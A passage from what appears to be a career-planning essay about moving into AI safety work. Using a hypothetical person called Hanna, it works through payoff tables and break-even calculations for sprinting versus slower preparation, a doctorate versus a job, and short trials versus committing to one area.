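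A calculation shows why the best time differs between them. Suppose Hanna's ability to help grows by 60% in her first year, 40% in the second and 30% in the third. Meanwhile, the value of a given amount of help falls by 25% a year, partly because it may come too late. If a year's work now is worth 1, the same year's work would be worth 1.20 after one year of preparation, 1.26 after two and 1.23 after three. So she would be most useful in about two years. A senior official whose ability grows by only 5% a year would be worth 21% less after waiting one year, and should act now. (Todd described the best year as the one where the two curves cross, but strictly it is the one where growth in ability stops making up for the fall in value.)

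Todd recommends a plan of about three months for people who want to move quickly. They start with a short reading list and an introductory course, then decide whether operations, communications, policy or technical research suits them best. They ask people at organisations they might join what to do in the next three months to become the best candidate for a particular role. They also apply widely and complete one project to show employers.

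Three months seems realistic for becoming a credible candidate, and perhaps for getting a job for someone with experience from elsewhere. That timeline is optimistic for Hanna, who has little of the experience employers struggle to find and might wait months for a fellowship to start.

### When a sprint beats a slower plan

One first-year university student has put this choice into numbers. In the example, a sprint means learning machine learning full time and trying to contribute to alignment research as soon as possible. The slower plan means staying at university, building foundations and perhaps helping to build the field. The payoffs are made up:

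| | Short timelines | Medium timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 |
| Slower plan | 0 | 50 |

If both timelines are equally likely, the sprint is worth 3.5 on average and the slower plan 25. If p is the chance of short timelines, the sprint is better when

5p + 2(1 − p) > 50(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 48/53, or about 91%. On these numbers, even someone who fully accepts Clark's forecast should choose the slower plan.

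The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. It equals the slower plan's advantage under medium timelines divided by the sum of that advantage and the sprint's advantage under short timelines. The next table uses different payoffs, again only for illustration.

| Change to the example | Chance of short timelines needed for the sprint |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| The slower plan also achieves 2 under short timelines | 94% |
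| A sprinter can slow down later and still achieve 35 under medium timelines | 75% |
| The sprint achieves 20 under short timelines | 71% |
| The slower plan achieves only 10 under medium timelines | 62% |
| The sprint achieves 20 and the slower plan only 10 | 29% |

The student's payoff of 2 for a sprinter under medium timelines looks too low. The student assumes that someone who rushes into research at 20 has used up their savings and never builds the foundations they skipped, whereas Todd, in arguing for urgency, assumes they can mostly recover. Hanna already has a degree, so a year of sprinting would probably set her back much less than it would set back someone who left university to do it.

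The payoff of 50 also looks high, because Todd's tenfold to hundredfold difference compares a graduate with someone who has ten years of experience in government, and medium timelines may allow only five or six. Some policy topics are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, so a beginner who picked one could quickly achieve more than 5. All three changes lower the threshold. If Hanna makes them, it could fall well below 60%, and a forecast like Clark's would then favour the sprint.

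So the student was right that the most likely scenario isn't always the one to plan for, but nobody else should use the 91% figure. Anyone using the calculation should spend more time on what each plan would achieve for them than on whether short timelines are 50% or 70% likely.

### A doctorate or a job now

Suppose Hanna can start a five-year doctorate or take a junior job in evaluations. In the job, she would do 1 unit of good a year. During the doctorate she would do only 0.3 units a year, because coursework and unrelated papers would take up most of her time, but afterwards she would do 2 units a year. The doctorate does more good in total only if her work continues to matter for more than eight and a half years from the day she starts.

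The table represents Todd's three scenarios with horizons of 3, 7 and 30 years. The last column shows a plan in which she takes the job and starts a doctorate after three years only if progress has clearly levelled off.

| How long her work matters | Job | Doctorate now | Job first, doctorate if progress levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 7 years | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 30 years | 30 | 51.5 | 48.5 |

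If the chances are 40%, 40% and 20%, the averages are 10 for the job, 12.9 for the doctorate and 13.7 for taking the job first. The doctorate does better than the job alone because one slow scenario contains so many years. Taking the job first does best because she loses only 3 units by waiting if progress is slow. If a unit of work is worth three times as much in the fastest scenario, as the case for urgency implies, taking the job first averages 16.1 and the doctorate 13.6.

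Waiting is less attractive if she can't tell after three years which scenario she is in. If she mistakes the seven-year scenario for the slow one and starts a doctorate, her average falls to 12.6, slightly less than if she starts now.

The kind of doctorate matters more. If her supervisor already works on AI safety and she can do 0.7 units a year from the first year, starting the doctorate now gives her 14.5 units on average, versus 14.1 if she takes the job first. So before accepting a place, she should ask what the supervisor's students produced in their first two years, and whether she could leave early with a master's degree.

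The assumption that a doctorate would double her output is also uncertain. If it mainly teaches her to run experiments, AI may do that better than she can before she graduates. A doctorate would be worth more if it taught her to choose questions and find errors in other people's work. It would also be worth more if she wanted to enter theory, where employers still look for deep mathematical knowledge. Todd's 2025 article advised against long training periods in general.

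If Hanna has an offer of a job or paid fellowship, taking it now is better than starting a doctorate, because none of her three areas requires one at the start. If she has no offer, a funded doctoral place with a good supervisor is much better than a year of unsuccessful applications, and she can keep applying during the doctorate.

### Three short trials or one commitment

Hanna could also spend her six months of savings on three two-month trials, or choose one area today. Suppose each area has a one-in-three chance of suiting her well, and she would do 2 units of good a year in an area that does and 1 in an area that doesn't. If she chooses at random, she would average 1.33 units a year. If the trials are reliable, trying all three gives her a 70% chance of finding at least one area that suits her, which raises the average to 1.70.

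She produces nothing during the trials, so her work would have to matter for about 28 months before she broke even. If she had ten years, this would hardly be a concern, but under the fastest forecasts 28 months is most of the time she has.

She can do better by ending her trials as soon as one goes well. If neither of the first two areas suits her, she goes straight into the third, because she would have no better area to move to whatever a trial there showed. Her chance of ending up in an area that suits her is still 70%, but she breaks even after about 15 months. Real trials are less reliable than this, which would lengthen both break-even periods, but a trial that produced something useful would shorten them.

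That favours starting with an evaluations project, because much of what she learned would be useful in either of the other areas. She should use AI agents for part of it, as she would in a real job, and judge herself mainly on how well she chose the question and caught mistakes. Meanwhile, she can apply for fellowships in more than one area. If one offers her a place with a mentor who answers messages, she should take it and drop the remaining trials.
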